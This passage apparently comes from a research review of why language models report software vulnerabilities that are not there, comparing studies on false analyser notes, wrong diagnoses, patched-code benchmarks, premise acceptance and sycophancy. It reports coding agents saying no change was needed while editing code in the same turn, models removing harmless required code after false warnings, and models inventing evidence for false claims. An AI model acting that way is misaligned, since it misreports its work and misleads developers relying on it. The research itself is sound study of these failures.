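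The models' answers suggest why. When a note falsely warned that a check was missing, a model typically went to the operation, quoted the check and concluded that the note was wrong. A true note listing the same check gave the model less reason to look. False assurances had the opposite effect, because models often repeated them as fact and moved on. They lowered recall by as much as 19 points compared with true notes.

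False alarms may even have been better than no notes. With true notes about operations near the fix, the share of patched functions that deepseek-chat cleared was 5 percentage points higher than with no notes, and deepseek-flash's share was 13 points higher, though only the 13-point rise was statistically significant. With false alarms, the shares were another 12 and 18 points higher. Some of the advantage of false alarms over true notes may be that they were easier to dismiss. True notes also list real gaps, such as a value that only the caller could have checked, and a model can't dismiss those by reading the function.

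The models flagged fewer patched functions when given the alarms, so the alarms didn't merely lower their threshold for reporting a bug. This doesn't prove that the models got better at telling vulnerable functions from patched ones, because a model that finds an error in the analyser's output might become more likely to answer "safe" about any function. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations because it included no vulnerable functions with a false alarm about some other operation.

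Liu and Gao then repeated the comparison on seven new models, having fixed their hypothesis in advance. They measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

alarm shift = P("vulnerable" with a false alarm) − P("vulnerable" with true notes)

assurance shift = P("safe" with a false assurance) − P("safe" with true notes)

The alarm shift averaged −0.06 in the new models, so false alarms again pushed verdicts slightly away from reporting a bug. The assurance shift averaged +0.11. The difference, calculated from the unrounded shifts, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive in six of the seven models.

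These results come from functions of at most 150 lines that the models saw in isolation. Real analysers also make mistakes that are harder to disprove than the ones Liu and Gao invented.

### How often models disputed the alarms, and what doubt costs

A search for phrases such as "false positive" or "inaccurate" gave a count of how often each model disputed the false notes.

| Model | Disputed false alarms | Disputed false assurances |
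|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 80% | 28% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 75% | 39% |
| kimi-k3 | 61% | 24% |
| kimi-k2.6 | 53% | 58% |
| deepseek-flash | 49% | 14% |
| qwen-plus | 36% | 45% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 26% | 7% |

In a sample of 80 answers, the search missed 24% to 30% of the disputes that two language models found, so the true rates are probably higher. After correcting for this, Liu and Gao estimate that models rejected 70% to 81% of false alarms and 43% to 50% of false assurances.

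In 14 of the 35 cases where qwen-plus disputed a false alarm, it still called the patched function vulnerable. The false alarm can't explain those verdicts, since the model had rejected it.

The high dispute rates might also mean that models dispute alarms whether or not they are true. Liu and Gao tested this by giving deepseek-chat the notes in a separate request. They asked the model to check each claim against the code and mark it confirmed, refuted or undecidable from the function alone.

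| Kind of claim | Claims | Refuted | Confirmed | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 428 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True concern | 488 | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| False assurance | 251 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| True assurance | 203 | 2% | 90% | 8% |

When asked to check, deepseek-chat refuted 79% of the false alarms, but it also refuted 45% of the true ones. The formula for d′ can measure how well the model told true claims from false ones if we count refuted claims instead of flagged functions. For alarms, d′ is z(79%) − z(45%) = 0.81 − (−0.13), or about 0.9. For assurances, the model refuted 76% of the false ones and 2% of the true ones, so d′ is 0.71 − (−2.05), or about 2.8. The model was therefore much better at judging assurances than alarms, and it rejected so many false alarms partly because it tended to reject alarms of any kind.

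When the model refutes a true concern, it hasn't necessarily missed a vulnerability. "This function never checks whether `u` is null" is true of `set_name`, but the function is sound unless some caller passes a null pointer. The model's mistakes also may not affect its final verdict. When Liu and Gao reran the audit on new functions with the refuted claims listed as contradicted by the code, deepseek-chat's accuracy with true notes didn't change.

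Doubting warnings can lead models to miss real bugs, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reports a test on 200 static-analysis warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When language models made the final decision on which warnings to dismiss, every model dismissed some of the confirmed bugs. Dismissing a warning is a stronger claim than confirming it, because one execution that triggers the error is enough to confirm a bug, while a justified dismissal requires that no possible execution triggers it.

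### False warnings to models that are writing code

Models were much less sceptical when a false warning was phrased as an order to change their own code. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that scans code as a model drafts it and inserts security warnings into the model's reasoning. They also tested how models responded when the scanner was wrong.

Researchers picked fifteen programming tasks that two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, had solved securely every time, then altered the scanner's rules to flag harmless code. Some rules flagged something the task required, such as any call to Python's hashing library in a task about hashing. Others flagged something the model could replace, such as `malloc`, a standard C function for reserving memory. One of these rules flagged a check for a null pointer.

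In one version of the test, the warning came after the model had finished, in a new instruction that claimed a security check had found an issue and told the model to fix it. The models accepted the warning and tried to remove the harmless code in 75% of 92 such rounds. That figure includes the 22% of rounds in which they also questioned the warning in their reasoning.

In the other version, the same kind of warning appeared in the middle of the reasoning, while the model was still drafting. Across 93 runs, the models refuted the warning in 45%, accepted it but checked the suggested fix against their plan in 38%, and carried on without addressing it in 17%.

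The difference also affected the finished programs. The table shows how many of 75 runs produced code that failed to compile, run or pass its functional tests.

| Model and timing of the warning | No false warning | Replaceable code flagged | Required code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after finishing | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen, during reasoning | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma, after finishing | 0 | 4 | 8 |
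| Gemma, during reasoning | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The counts are small, but late warnings did the most damage when they flagged code the task required. They also made the models redo a lot of work, since the median number of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) rose to 2.8 to 4.4 times its usual level.

The warnings given during drafting and those given afterward both told the model to fix the problem, so that instruction alone can't explain the difference. While still drafting, a model can weigh the warning against its plan, but once it has finished, the warning arrives as a new task, and the obvious way to complete it is to change something.

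In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) more directly separated judging a claim from acting on it. They gave five models 538 short Python programs, each with a real bug. One set of instructions described the bug correctly. Another confidently placed the bug in a different part of the program and told the model what to change there.

The models repaired fewer programs when they were given the wrong diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 485 with the correct diagnosis and 323 with the wrong one. GPT-5.3 Codex had the smallest drop, from 518 to 459. When the researchers showed the same models the wrong diagnosis and asked only whether it was correct, they overwhelmingly answered that it wasn't.

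GPT-5.3 Codex still repaired 85% of the programs after receiving the wrong diagnosis, so Jaiswal and colleagues go too far in concluding that models in general recognise a wrong instruction and follow it anyway. Comparing the wrong diagnosis with the correct one also exaggerates the harm, because the correct diagnosis revealed the answer. A fairer baseline is no diagnosis, and the three open-weight models did worse with the wrong diagnosis than with none. Four of the five models also ran without extended reasoning, so they had little chance to examine the instruction before writing code.

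Models also make unnecessary changes when nobody points to a problem. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had coding agents, models that can edit files, work on 60 small codebases chosen because they were already clean. A simulated user asked each agent ten times to refactor the code, meaning to improve its structure without changing what it does, but never named a problem or a place to change.

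None of the five models declined to edit at first, and only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended without an edit. The first round of edits improved standard measures of code quality, so some of the early changes were justified. Later rounds mostly added code without further improvement. Agents sometimes said that no change was needed but edited the code in the same turn.

More specific instructions didn't solve this. When a simulated expert gave concrete refactoring directions in a further test, the agents rewrote even more code before they first stopped.

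### Prompts that dictate the answer

The code-smell study from the previous section gave models a false premise and also told them what to answer. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, on 700 code samples covering four kinds of smell. About 18% of the samples contained the smell in question.

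The neutral prompt asked the model to rate the smell's severity. Three misleading prompts said the code was clean, on the grounds that it followed good design principles, that it had passed static analysis, or that the user was completely confident. All three also asked the model to rate the severity as "none". A model could therefore give the wrong answer because it believed the premise or because it followed the instruction, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

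Changing only the prompt altered between 38% and 73% of the verdicts, depending on the model, the smell and the prompt. Fahad and colleagues also report "false alignment" rates of up to 100%, defined as the share of biased prompts that led to an incorrect agreement. These figures can't be right under that definition, because most of the samples were clean and agreeing with the prompt was usually correct. The rates probably count correct agreements too.

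The loss of recall is better evidence. As a remedy, the researchers used a prompt that made the model gather evidence first. In it, they labelled the user's statement an "unverified external claim", gave the model a checklist of signs to look for in the code, and told it to work out the severity from the signs it found. Recall was much higher with this prompt than with the claim about static analysis.

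| Smell | Llama, false premise | Llama, evidence first | Qwen, false premise | Qwen, evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (a class that does too much) | 18% | 43% | 3% | 56% |
| Feature envy (code that relies too much on another class) | 0% | 59% | 0% | 39% |
| Data class (a class that only stores data) | 2% | 52% | 2% | 35% |
| Long method | 4% | 56% | 0% | 63% |

The new prompt combined a warning about the user's claim with a checklist and a scoring rule, so it isn't clear which of these helped. Fahad and colleagues compared its recall only with that of the misleading prompts, so some of the gain may come from no longer telling the model to answer "none".

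The evidence-first prompt can also cause over-reporting. Its scoring rule counts one or two weak signs as a "minor" smell, a low threshold. When Qwen looked for data classes with this prompt, only 18% of its reports were correct. About 20% of the data-class samples in the full collection had that smell, so flagging samples at random would have been correct about as often.

Liu and Gao's results are another reason to be cautious about a prompt that someone has tested only once. They tried several ways of making models question false assurances, and rewriting each assurance as a claim to verify worked best. It raised recall from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose the method. On new functions, recall rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

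Checking the claims in a separate request worked better. On 300 new pairs, it raised deepseek-chat's recall under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could have been due to chance.

None of the misleading prompts in the code-smell study claimed that clean code had a smell. The study is therefore evidence that small models follow a false premise when the prompt also tells them what to answer, but not that they would accept a false report of a smell.

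### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that a model that already flags almost everything can't flag much more. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that asserting a bug generally had little effect on an already high rate of alarms on patched files. Similarly, in Liu and Gao's experiment, kimi-k2.6 cleared only 22% of patched functions when it had true notes, and neither kind of false note changed that rate. This doesn't explain deepseek-chat, which flagged about a third of the patched functions when it had true notes. It had ample room to flag more after a false alarm, but it flagged fewer.

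A better explanation for Liu and Gao's results is that a model can check a specific claim against the code. Their alarms named an operation and a check that was supposedly missing, but the function's code contained that check. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, a "VULNERABLE" label with no location or reason made most models flag sound code more often than a "SAFE" label did. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including their baselines, and neither tested both a vague assertion and a specific false claim on the same model and functions.

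Specific claims aren't always easy to disprove. Deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm claiming that an operation near the fix lacked a check, but only 70% of those about operations elsewhere in the function. In the SecReason test, the warnings named both the suspect code and the supposed weakness, yet the models usually accepted them when the code was already finished. Often the models couldn't disprove a warning by finding a check in the code. To reject a warning about a hashing call, for example, a model has to decide that this use of hashing is safe, which takes more judgement than finding a line.

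How the model is asked to use the claim seems to matter at least as much. In the experiment by Jaiswal and colleagues, models recognised a wrong diagnosis when asked to judge it but did worse when asked to act on it. Asking a model to reconsider can have a similar effect. In a pilot with 30 pairs, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to revisit its verdicts in light of the analyser's concerns. It changed seven verdicts, and five of the changes were new false alarms on patched functions.

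"Find the vulnerability" is more like an instruction, such as "fix it", than a claim to check, and it gives the model nothing specific to disprove. The models' success at rejecting false alarms is therefore weak evidence that they would avoid reporting a nonexistent vulnerability when given this prompt. Someone who suspects a particular flaw could instead state the suspicion and ask whether the code confirms it, refutes it or leaves it open. Judging by deepseek-chat's results, the model would then reject most false suspicions, but also nearly half the true ones.

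## Tests on code that has been fixed or was never flawed

Researchers can also measure over-reporting by keeping the prompt the same and changing the code. They give a model a flawed function, then the patched version, and check whether it still reports a flaw. Some tests instead use code that never had a flaw but looks as if it does.

Most tests on fixed code don't include a second run with neutral wording, so they can't show whether a false bug report comes from affirmation bias or from misreading the code.

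### SecLLMHolmes and the models of 2023

Ullah and colleagues built an early test of this kind, SecLLMHolmes, and ran eight models on it, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. It has 228 pieces of code and 17 prompt templates. The researchers wrote 48 by hand, as pairs of vulnerable and patched programs, and took 30 from real projects, covering 15 vulnerabilities before and after the fix. The other 150 are variations, with changes such as new variable names that shouldn't stop an expert from reaching the right verdict. All eight models had high false-positive rates and flagged patched code as still vulnerable.

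One of the handwritten programs replaced special characters in its input with longer codes. It reserved four bytes for each character, but an ampersand becomes `&amp;`, which takes five, so a string of ampersands overflowed the buffer. The researchers asked each model whether the program could write past the end of a buffer, ten times for the flawed version and ten times for a patched one. For both versions, a PaLM 2 chat model and CodeLlama 34B answered yes every time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 always answered no. A test on the patched program alone would have given GPT-4 a perfect score and CodeLlama zero, although neither could tell the two versions apart.

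That question allowed a yes or a no, so the false alarms occurred even without a prompt that presupposed a flaw. The rest of the prompt also affected the results, but unpredictably. Another program had originally been open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. GPT-4 classified the patched version as safe in all ten runs with the plain question, but in none when the prompt also described it as a security expert. With a differently worded expert prompt, it again classified the program as safe in all ten runs.

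Superficial changes to the code, such as renaming functions or variables or adding library functions, also led to wrong answers in up to 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. One such change added a safe use of a risky function such as `strcpy`. Real code was even harder, and GPT-4 correctly judged both the flawed and fixed versions for only two of the 15 real vulnerabilities (13%), according to *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025).

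### A patched function from FreeBSD

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and showcased a vulnerability the model had found in the FreeBSD operating system. Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that eight much cheaper models also found it when he gave them the function that contained it. Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. A reader, Chase Brower, then gave the patched function to one of the eight, GPT-OSS-20b, and it still reported a vulnerability. In response, Fort ran the original and patched functions through the models three times each.

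The function builds a message header in a 128-byte buffer. Fixed fields take up 32 bytes, which leaves 96 for the sender's credentials. Their length, `oa_length`, comes from a network packet and can be up to 400 bytes, so the original function could write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer. The patch rejects any length that doesn't fit.

| Model | Flagged the original function | Cleared the patched function |
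|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All six models found the overflow every time, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched function they reported a vulnerability that wasn't there. Fort also tried a seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, but has only one result for it on the patched function, which was also a false alarm.

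In simplified form, the new check is:

```c
if (oa->oa_length > sizeof(rpchdr) - 32)
    return FALSE;
```

The models most often argued that an attacker could send a negative length, which would pass the check because it is smaller than 96. This is wrong because FreeBSD declares `oa_length` as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. That declaration is in a separate header file, so a model that saw only the function might not have known about it. But the argument fails even for a signed integer. When C compares a signed integer with the result of `sizeof`, it converts the signed integer to unsigned, so −1 becomes a very large positive number and the function rejects it. A model could have worked that out from the check and the rules of C.

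GPT-OSS-20b and Kimi K2 weren't simply guessing "vulnerable", because in Fort's first test they had correctly calculated that 96 bytes remained in the buffer and so had identified what the original function lacked. Once the patch supplied it, they gave a false reason why it didn't work. This is consistent with affirmation bias, and Fort says his prompt had probably "coaxed" the models to some degree to look for vulnerabilities. In the first test, he had also told them that `oa_length` came from the network, which pointed them to that field. But he didn't try a neutral prompt, and a model that misinterprets signed integers could make the same mistake with any prompt.

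Three runs on one function are also very few. A model that clears the function half the time has a one in eight chance of clearing it all three times, and the same chance of never clearing it. Fort has a commercial interest too, since he argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE's business is such a system. False alarms on patched code support that argument, but they make his original result for the cheap models less impressive.

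### Code that only looks vulnerable

Fort's other test of false alarms uses a short Java program from a set of security exercises published by OWASP, a software security foundation. The program puts three items in a list, removes one and reads another. The variable `param` holds whatever the user typed, and Java counts list positions from 0.

| Line of code | The list afterwards |
|---|---|
| `valuesList.add("safe")` | "safe" |
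| `valuesList.add(param)` | "safe", user input |
| `valuesList.add("moresafe")` | "safe", user input, "moresafe" |
| `valuesList.remove(0)` | user input, "moresafe" |
| `bar = valuesList.get(1)` | no change; `bar` is now "moresafe" |

The program then inserts `bar` into a database query as the password. Removing the first item from the list moves the others down by one, so position 1 holds the fixed text "moresafe" and the user's input never reaches the query. The code still looks like a textbook SQL injection, because if `bar` held the user's input, an attacker could type a quotation mark followed by database commands, and the database would run them. A good reviewer would say that the program is safe but fragile, since a small change to the list could let the user's input into the query.

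Fort's detailed results cover 33 models. He marked 6 as right, 20 as wrong, and the other 7 as borderline, unclear or inconsistent between runs.

| Developer | Right | Borderline, unclear or inconsistent | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 models | 8 models |
| OpenAI | o3, GPT-OSS-20b | 2 models | 8 models |
| Google and others | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 | 1 model | 4 models |

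Fort describes this as close to inverse scaling, where small models do better than large ones. His results hardly support that, because o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the strongest models of their time, while small models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed.

The models also failed in different ways. Claude 3 Haiku called the program a "classic SQL injection", apparently without following the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the list but got the positions wrong. GPT-OSS-120b worked through the list and still called the problem critical. Only GPT-OSS-120b's error is hard to explain as a failure to trace the code, so it is the most likely of the three to reflect a bias towards reporting.

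GPT-OSS-120b was also the only model that cleared the patched FreeBSD function every time, but all three models that never cleared it got the Java program right. The outcome depended on whether a model could follow the particular code. If over-reporting were mainly a fixed tendency of certain models, the same ones should have failed both tests.

The test covers only one program, though, and its source is so well known that Fort thinks it was almost certainly in the training data of large models. He first ran it in May 2025, and many of the models on his list are now old.

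### Right verdicts and right reasons on both versions

A model can also reach the right verdict on patched or vulnerable code for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked explanations as well as verdicts. Ten models, including Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, were given the vulnerable and patched code for 114 known vulnerabilities, along with related code from the same project. One prompt asked whether the code contained a vulnerability, and the other asked about a specific type. GPT-5 then compared each explanation with the documented cause of the flaw.

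The verdicts were correct in 2,394 of 4,560 cases, or 52.5%, when guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-5 judged the explanation wrong in 30.3% of those correct verdicts. People who checked 400 of its judgements disagreed with 9% of the "wrong" ones and 1.5% of the "right" ones. If those rates apply here, about 29% of the correct verdicts had a wrong explanation. In an extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable code when asked the open question, but identified the actual flaw in less than 10%.

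All ten models reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of the pairs. Lu and colleagues conclude that after correctly identifying a vulnerability, a model fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time. That doesn't follow, because the 30% is a share of all pairs, including those in which the model never identified the vulnerability. For example, if a model correctly identifies the vulnerability in 50% of the pairs and reasons correctly about both versions in 28%, it understands the fix in 56% of the cases in which it identified the vulnerability.

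The answer format may also have encouraged false reports, because every response had to include a field for the root cause, even when the code was patched. Such a field suggests that there is a flaw, as does the request for a fix in Farrag's experiment. Lu and colleagues didn't test the effect of leaving it out.

They also score the two versions by different rules. For vulnerable code, a model has to answer "vulnerable" and give the right cause. For patched code, "safe" is correct, but "vulnerable" is also accepted if the explanation recognises the fix or raises another concern without claiming that the old flaw remains. This allows for the model having noticed a real problem, but the procedure does not require the other concern to be real, so a model could earn credit by inventing a different flaw. The rule probably had little effect on the totals, since it applied to only 14 of the 400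 answers that people checked.

### Other flaws in patched code

Such a rule is tempting because some patches don't work. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to fully remove the vulnerability.

A working patch can also leave a different flaw in place. Suppose that `set_name`, the example from the first section, had both a faulty length check and the line `printf(input)`. That line treats the user's text as formatting instructions, which can let an attacker read or overwrite memory. If a patch fixed only the length check, the function would be labeled "sound", and a model's correct report of the `printf` line would count as a false positive.

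In other cases, the report is false but nobody could tell from the function alone. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* gives an example involving the vulnerability CVE-2017-7875. A function kept the running length of a message in a variable that could hold only numbers up to 65,535. Longer messages made the count wrap around to a small number, so the program reserved too little memory and then wrote past the end of it. The patch switched to a type that holds much larger numbers. Given the patched function, GPT-4o warned that the call reserving the memory, `erealloc`, might fail and return a null pointer, which the next line would then use. This was a reasonable concern, because the standard C function `realloc` does behave that way. This project's own `erealloc` shuts the program down instead, but its code was outside the function GPT-4o was given.

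Researchers disagree about how to score a report like this.

- PrimeVul's pair test counts any flag on a patched function as an error.
- The lenient rule in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* counts it as an error only if the model claims that the repaired flaw is still there.
- Its strict rule has the researchers tell the model to disregard the other flaw and look again, until it either reports the repaired one or runs out of attempts.
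- *From SFT to RL* (2026) puts such reports in a separate category, "unknown".

The lenient rule is a fair test of whether a model understood a particular fix, but it measures over-reporting poorly because a model can invent a new flaw in every patched function without being penalized. PrimeVul's rule can penalize a model for reporting a real flaw that the patch didn't fix. The "unknown" category reflects the uncertainty better, but somebody still has to check which of the unknown flaws exist.

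Correcting labels doesn't necessarily raise models' scores. *VulValidate* checked labels by running the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code, and every detector it tested had a lower F1 score against the corrected labels. Those detectors were trained on the original labels, including the mistakes, so the result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots.

### Results for models of late 2026

*SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) scored newer models by both the ordinary rule and a lenient one. It used 200 pairs from PrimeVul and let the models search the rest of the project's code. In the first phase, the prompt told the model to "hunt" for exploitable statements. In the second, a separate session had to use evidence from the code to confirm each suspicion, rule it out or mark it uncertain. A function counted as flagged if the model confirmed at least one suspicion. The d′ and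 c values below follow from the two flagging rates.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | d′ | c | Pairs right, ordinary rule | Pairs right, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 94% | 54% | 1.41 | −0.81 | 42% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 89% | 52% | 1.15 | −0.63 | 39% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 61% | 0.71 | −0.62 | 29.5% | 57.5% |
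| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 37% | 0.55 | 0.06 | 26% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 42% | 23% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 23.5% | 27% |

Opus 5.5 separates vulnerable from patched functions much better than the models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test, where GPT-5.2 had a d′ of about 0.5 and Opus 4.8 about 0.4. Part of the improvement may come from access to the rest of the code. But Opus 5.5 flagged more than half of the patched functions, because its threshold for reporting a flaw is low. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold (c = 0), it would flag about 24% of the patched functions and 76% of the vulnerable ones. More reasoning effort raised its recall but didn't make it flag fewer patched functions. Pinzger and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

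The gap between the last two columns is large because most of the flags on patched functions were unrelated to the repaired flaw. Opus 5.5, at its higher effort, flagged 108 of the 200 patched functions. Its published scores under the lenient rule imply that it reported the old flaw as still present in only 18 or 19 of them. In the other 90 or so, it reported different flaws, and nobody established whether those were real. It could therefore have made false reports on anywhere from about 9% to 54% of the patched functions. This is the best recent result on the question, and narrowing the range would require experts or working exploits to check some 90 functions.

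The test has no neutral control. Its first phase told models to look for exploitable statements, which encourages them to find some, and every model suggested candidates in nearly all the patched functions. The second phase, whose instruction didn't favor any answer, eliminated most of these candidates. It is unknown how many would have remained if the first instruction had also been neutral.

### Patched code and other sound code

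Pinzger and colleagues calculate that if 3% of a project's functions were vulnerable, a developer using Opus 5.5 would have to check about 20 flagged functions to find each vulnerable one. This assumes that the model would flag ordinary functions as often as patched ones, which is probably too pessimistic. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five models to detect vulnerabilities. Without training in step-by-step reasoning, the models scored well when the non-vulnerable samples were unrelated functions, but they often wrongly flagged patched ones. Unlike patched code, an unrelated function may contain nothing suspicious.

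The rates on other sound code aren't low, though. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a balanced set of 150 vulnerable and benign samples in C, Java and Python. Given the same prompt, the models flagged between 15% and 46% of the benign samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43%, compared with 63% of the patched functions in the neutral condition of Shahriar and colleagues' experiment. Its d′ was also much higher in the Dahiya test, at about 1.6 compared with 0.27. The two tests used different prompts and data, so the type of sound code explains only some of these differences. Dahiya and colleagues also developed a competing model, which had the lowest false-positive rate in their test, at 9.7%.

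Some models rate the patched version of a function as more likely to be vulnerable than the original. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-JEV*, had models score how likely each function was to be vulnerable. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, gave the patched function the higher score in 60.5% of 271 pairs. After ordinary training on labelled functions, the figure rose to 67.2%. Zhao and colleagues think the model may treat the checks added by a patch as signs of risk. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) reports the same problem in other detectors and finds that it gets worse as fixes add more length to the function. Training models to rank vulnerable functions above their patched versions can counteract the problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model this way, it gave the vulnerable function the higher score in 56% to 81% of pairs, depending on the test set.

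The wording of the question probably did not cause this reversal. Both versions came with the same prompt, and a prompt that assumes a flaw should make a model more suspicious of both, not mainly of the repaired one. At least in these small models, part of the over-reporting on patched code comes from misreading the fix.

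## Explanations for why models report bugs that are not there

A false report has at least five possible causes, and several can act at once. The change that should reduce false reports is different for each cause.

| Possible cause | What should reduce false reports |
|---|---|
| The model accepts what the question takes for granted | A neutral question |
| Sycophancy: the model agrees with what the user seems to believe | Signs that the user has no opinion or thinks the code is sound |
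| The task leaves no room for "nothing found" | An explicit way to report that there is no flaw |
| Training rewarded the model for finding errors | Training that also rewards it for clearing sound code |
| The model can't follow the code | A more capable model, more context, or a chance to run the code |

### Accepting the premise

People usually go along with what a speaker takes for granted. Someone who hears "I have to pick up my sister" doesn't ask whether the speaker has a sister. Linguists call this accommodation. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses the idea to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

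Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, measured how the strength of a premise affects the answer. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five strengths. The weakest was a neutral question, and the next two expressed a tentative belief and then a firm one. The fourth asked for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demanded one with evidence. Even models that reasoned before answering failed to dispute 26% to 42% of the false claims, and at the fifth strength they failed to dispute 37% to 70%. (Some of those responses were noncommittal.)

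The last two strengths changed the task as well as the premise, because they asked for a text that nobody could honestly write if the claim was false. The researchers found invented evidence in about 12% of 240 responses that supported false claims, almost all of it at those two strengths. "Find the vulnerability" is a similar request, so models may invent some flaws because they were told to produce one, whether or not they have accepted the premise.

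In security tests, the premise that a bug exists can explain only part of the over-reporting, because the models that Shahriar and colleagues tested flagged about two thirds of patched functions even when the question was neutral.

Telling models to look for false premises also leads them to reject many true ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared ordinary answering, which rarely rejected a false premise, with methods that first check what a question assumes. In one test of this check, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of false premises about cancer, but also 67% of true ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.0, close to deepseek-chat's when it checked alarms about code. On simpler questions about facts from Wikidata, with web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of false premises and 24% of true ones, for a d′ of about 2.2.

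Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary answering is best overall, because only about 13% of the 100 real user questions they examined had a false premise. They weight each method's scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises

That conclusion doesn't carry over to a search for bugs. If someone asks a model to find the vulnerability in each function of a project, the premise is false for nearly every function, and the weights are roughly reversed. A method that rejects too many premises would then look much better, although it would still miss real flaws.

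### Sycophancy

A model might also name a flaw because the user seems to expect one. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite work by Sharma and colleagues showing that assistants trained on human feedback favor responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. The paper suggests that coding agents show "task-level sycophancy" when they go along with a bug report without questioning whether the bug exists. Sathyanathan and colleagues also suspect sycophancy, but their experiment didn't separate sycophancy from acceptance of the premise.

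Sycophancy depends on what the user thinks, but a model can also reason from a false premise without adapting to the user's opinion. *FramingQA* (2026), a test covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, makes this distinction and attributes framing effects to the premise rather than to social pressure. Other tests don't separate the two causes. SYCON, a sycophancy test, fails any response that treats a false presupposition as true, according to the grading instructions reproduced in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), so a model could fail for either reason.

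A prompt can change how often some models flag patched code even when it states no opinion about the code's security. In one manipulation, Shahriar and colleagues attributed the code either to a long-time contributor known for efficiency improvements or to a newcomer whose earlier contribution had been rejected as inefficient, then asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. The five open-weight models flagged patched functions an average of 23 points more often when the code was attributed to the newcomer. In the three commercial models, the rate changed by less than 4 points.

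Sycophancy in the strict sense can't explain the 23 points, since the user expressed no belief to agree with. The models could have inferred that the user was suspicious, but a simpler explanation is that any negative wording near the code makes them more willing to flag it. GPT-5.2 flagged less code when told the code was vulnerable, which is also hard to explain as agreement with the user.

### A preference for "yes"

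People answering surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. If models did the same, asking "Is there a vulnerability?" would produce too many reports, even though the question doesn't assume there is one. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for this tendency in five models, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question named two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was.

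In English, the models showed the opposite tendency. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 when the question named both options, but answered "yes" only 1,249 times when asked about the first option alone. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning, but the published counts don't support this. When asked whether it disagreed with the first option, GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, fewer than the 2,129 times needed to match its neutral answers. Braun compares the 1,476 with the 1,265 times the model chose the second option in the neutral question, although "no" now meant choosing the first. In the English results, all five models seem instead to tend to reject whatever the question states. Some of the shift may come from the order of the options, since the neutral question always put the same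 one first.

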